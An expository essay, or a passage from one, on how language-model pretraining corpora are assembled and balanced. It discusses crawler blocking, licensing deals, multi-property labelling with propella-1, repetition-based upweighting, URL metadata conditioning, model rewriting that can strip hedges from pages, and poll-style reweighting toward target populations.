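Website owners can use a robots.txt file or their terms of service to ask crawlers to stay away. A crawler can ignore the file, but many developers say they respect it. Many more owners began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, as they learned that developers were training models on their pages.

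The best-known count of crawling restrictions is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, which examined the sites behind C4. According to Langlais and colleagues, it found that sites supplying 5% of C4's tokens had fully blocked crawling within a year, and that terms of service restricted 45% of the tokens. Blocks were most common among well-maintained sites, and full blocks covered 28% of the text from the most important of these.

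Blocking doesn't remove pages from older crawls. A developer who respects the blocks can still use a newspaper's articles from 2019 but not those from 2026, so the newspaper's reporting in the corpus gradually goes out of date. Shops and political campaigns want to be found and have less reason to block crawlers. New crawls, which also contain a growing share of machine-written pages, could therefore contain less professional journalism and a larger share of promotion.

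Some publishers that block AI crawlers also license their articles to AI developers. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, among others. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon. Such deals restore access to edited journalism, but only for developers who can pay and mostly from publishers large enough to negotiate. Local newspapers and individual bloggers are unlikely to get offers. The licensed text also includes opinion columns. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of it enters pretraining, because some agreements are mainly about showing articles in an assistant's answers.

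Blocks and licences change *k*, the chance that a crawler saves the page, in the formula for a voice's share. This chance used to be about the same for every developer who used Common Crawl. It now depends on which contracts a developer has signed.

### Eighteen labels instead of one score

Developers who keep crawled pages can at least describe them in more detail. A single quality score ranks a dull but accurate legal analysis and a lively advertisement on the same scale. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each document with 18 properties, including its type, educational value, depth of reasoning, commercial bias and intended audience. A developer could then select, for example, pages with good reasoning and no marketing, whatever their educational value.

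Language models produced the labels at every stage. The team wrote about 8,000 words of instructions and had several large models label sample documents. They then trained three small models on the results and used the largest to label just over three billion documents from existing corpora. They tested the small models by comparing their labels on 3,000 documents with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The largest scored 0.779 on a combined scale where 1 means full agreement. Nobody compared the labels with human judgments, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini and their own models may make the same mistakes.

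The labels show large differences between sources. The table compares German web pages in the FineWeb-2 corpus with German documents in FinePDFs, a corpus of text from PDF files. The document counts are calculated from the percentages.

| | FineWeb-2 | FinePDFs |
|---|---|---|
| German documents | 496 million | 36 million |
| Share rated excellent in quality | 2.4% | 21.4% |
| Number rated excellent | 11.9 million | 7.7 million |
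| Share with high educational value | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Number with high educational value | 3.0 million | 2.7 million |

PDFs are about nine times as likely as web pages to get the top rating, probably because people use the format for reports, papers and manuals. But there are so many more web pages that a developer who used only the PDFs would lose most of the top-rated documents.

Idahl and colleagues also examined Nemotron-CC, in which Nvidia sorted crawled pages into five quality tiers. They labelled 10,000 documents from each tier. Higher tiers were better on average, but even the top tier contained heavy marketing, padded text and incomplete documents. Separate labels could identify these problems, which the single quality score had missed.

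None of the 18 properties measures calibration or checks whether a document's conclusions are right. The closest are commercial bias, which would catch an advertiser's exaggerations but not a columnist's, and reasoning. The top label for reasoning, "analytical", is for documents that argue in several steps from evidence and may consider more than one perspective. This seems to describe Tetlock's foxes, but a hedgehog who argues fluently from one big idea could easily earn the label too, because the instructions suggest looking for words such as "because", "therefore", "thus" and "hence" and don't list "however", "although" or "perhaps".

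The scheme also has no obvious place for practical wisdom. It sorts subjects into 37 business sectors, with separate ones for gambling and commercial aviation, while family life would probably go under "general interest". An account of a parent's last illness is a narrative, so it would score low on reasoning unless the author analysed what happened. A top quality rating requires polished, error-free prose, which counts against people writing in their second language. The rating doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text, so a machine-written article can be "excellent".

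When the paper appeared, Idahl and colleagues had not trained any model on text selected with these labels. They call doing so the most important next step. The labels are public, so other researchers could use them to study how a corpus's composition affects a model's opinions or confidence.

### Repeating some sources

Upweighting changes proportions without discarding a source altogether. If source *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of the collected text and the model goes through it *r*ᵢ times, its share of training is

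*r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σⱼ *r*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

A source with 2% of the text, repeated six times while everything else appears once, makes up about 11% of training.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives a well-known example of upweighting. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Pages that Reddit users had linked to made up about 4% of the collected tokens but 22% of the training mix, so upweighting increased the influence of Reddit users' tastes nearly sixfold.

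To choose their weights, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each source that was large enough, and tested each model. They used their judgment to raise the weights of sources whose models did well and lower the others, aiming to repeat no source more than six times in a trillion tokens of training. They assumed the smaller sources were good and repeated them six times. An automatic method for setting weights did no better.

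They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on this mixture, and it beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proportions, because the text itself was also different. Wettig and colleagues' experiment, in which rebalancing topics and formats raised average scores, is better evidence that proportions matter.

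Repetition can correct only so much skew. In the invented example from the start, ninety careful people write 90 pages and ten confident people write 400. To give the careful writers 90% of the training text, a developer would have to repeat their pages 40 times. Six repetitions would bring them to 540 of 940 pages, or 57%. The developer could then reach 90% by also discarding 85% of the confident pages, if a program could tell the two groups' pages apart.

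Including a careful writer's page six times also adds no one else's experience, and heavy repetition makes a model more likely to memorise the wording. When Kandpal and colleagues doubled the training to two trillion tokens, they had to train on some sources up to 16 times, which they suspect limited the model's performance.

### Telling the model where a page came from

A developer can also keep every source and label it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put a page's web address in front of its text during the first 90% of training. The model could use the address to predict the text but didn't have to predict the address. For the last 10% they left the addresses out so the finished model would also work without them.

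A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one on standard tests while using 33% less training data. Users could also steer it by starting a prompt with a web address. Wikipedia's address made harmful output less likely, and an invented one, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

A page's web address is a strong clue to who wrote it, so the model can learn separately how a hospital and a vitamin seller write about vaccines, and developers don't have to discard either site. This could preserve rare voices better than filtering does.

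But the method probably has little effect on what the model writes when a prompt contains no address, and users have to know which address to include. An address also identifies only a site, so it can't distinguish a wise forum reply from a harmful one. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether addresses affect calibration or opinions.

Labels can describe the text instead of its source. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used a program to score passages for faults such as toxicity, marked them as good or bad, and trained small models on them. Asking the models for "good" text reduced the unwanted content by up to a factor of ten, even though they had also trained on the bad passages. A developer could in principle mark overconfident passages the same way, but would need a program that recognises overconfidence, and the three billion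 labels from Idahl and colleagues don't provide one.

### Pages rewritten by a model

Rewriting changes the text itself. Nvidia used a language model to produce nearly two trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC this way. The model rewrote low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It turned high-scoring pages into questions and answers, condensed passages and lists of facts, which gave Nvidia several versions of each good page to train on.

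BeyondWeb (2025) rewrites web pages in a wider range of formats. It comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Idahl and colleagues cite the company's claim that models train 7.7 times as fast on this data as on ordinary web text, meaning they reach the same test scores with about an eighth of the tokens. The company's own researchers measured this on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

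Rewriting could correct one unfairness of quality filters, which can discard useful pages because they are badly written. If a model tidies up a home inspector's page about damp, his knowledge can stay in the corpus. The same applies to someone who writes useful pages but makes mistakes in English.

The rewriting model may remove doubt along with the mistakes. Suppose a father writes on a forum that his son stopped refusing to go to school after they began walking there together. He adds that the boy may have just grown out of it, and that his sister thinks they should have been stricter. A rewritten version might read: "Walking to school with a child can reduce school refusal." This is clearer and keeps the main fact, but it leaves out the father's uncertainty, the other explanation and his sister's disagreement. These correspond closely to the three components of wisdom that are most important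 to preserve in the corpus.

None of the work described here reports how often this happens. A model might keep the hedges, and instructions could require it to, but some loss is likely for several reasons. Wikipedia's style favours plain statements. Turning a page into questions and answers usually produces one answer to each question, even if five people on the page gave different ones. The rewriting models have also been through post-training, in which raters tend to prefer answers without hedges. The style this produces could then enter the next model's pretraining text, where it would look like the style of human authors. Researchers could check for this loss easily by counting hedges and opposing views in the same pages before and after rewriting.

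Rewriting also replaces the wording of millions of authors with that of one model, whose consistent mistakes won't average out. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare kinds of text disappeared first. Rephrasing is less extreme because each rewrite starts from a human-written page, and developers normally mix the results with original text.

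Even old documents may contain some rewriting. Scanning software often misreads worn print, and Langlais and colleagues built a model to correct the errors. They report that the model is generally faithful to the original but can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages. A few sentences attributed to a newspaper of 1870 may therefore be a modern model's reconstruction.

The Common Pile avoids most of these problems by excluding text generated by language models. It excludes this text because the legal status is unclear, but the exclusion also protects human voices.

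### What should a corpus represent?

Pollsters correct a skewed sample by weighting. If women are half of the population and a quarter of the respondents, each woman's answer counts double and each man's counts two thirds. The general rule is

weight of a group = its share of the target / its share of the sample

Reweighting requires a target and a way to tell who belongs to which group, and a web corpus usually lacks both. Kuntz and Silva roughly estimate that women wrote 26.5% of GPT-3's training text. Weights of about 1.9 for women's pages and 0.7 for men's would equalize the shares, and 1.9 is well below the six repetitions that Kandpal and colleagues allowed. But few pages state their author's sex, and many have several authors or no particular author. Women who write online also aren't a random sample of women, so equal shares would still leave out women who only read.

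Equal shares also suit questions of opinion better than questions of fact. For questions of judgment, nobody has a list of wise judgments to use as a target. Ziems and colleagues argue more generally that aims of this kind have no universal solution, because people disagree about what is a benefit or a harm. Leaving the data unchanged is no more neutral, since it accepts the web's existing proportions.

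In practice, developers aim for high benchmark scores. The Common Pile set its weights partly by test results, and the case for using source addresses and rewritten text also rests mainly on such results. Scores are easy to compare, and a model that knows more science is more useful. But these tests don't measure calibration or balance, so tuning a mixture to them could make a model less modest or less even-handed without changing its score.

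Some projects have tried to include a wider range of voices. BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers, built the ROOTS corpus in 2022 to train its model BLOOM. The corpus covers 46 human languages, and around 30% of it is English. People who knew each language helped choose sources, which supplied about 62% of the text, and most of the rest came from a filtered web crawl. Choosing sources this way gives speakers some say in how a corpus represents them, but the volunteers were mostly researchers and, like Wikipedia's editors, were not a random sample.

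Wikipedia has the most explicit rule about views. Its editors are supposed to present every significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, so an article on a disputed subject should describe the disagreement and identify the sides. The rule gives editors a target they can argue about and enforce, but coverage still depends on what the publishers of those sources select, and the rule deliberately gives little space to views that only unpublished people hold.

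None of these collections selects text for calibration or wisdom. Calibration would be easier to select for. Many newspapers in Common Corpus are dated, so researchers could extract their predictions, check them against what happened, and give more weight to newspapers whose predictions were no more confident than their accuracy justified. This could work for elections, wars and harvests. It would not help with a decision such as whether to take a job abroad, because even if someone goes and is unhappy, nobody will know how things would have turned out had she stayed.
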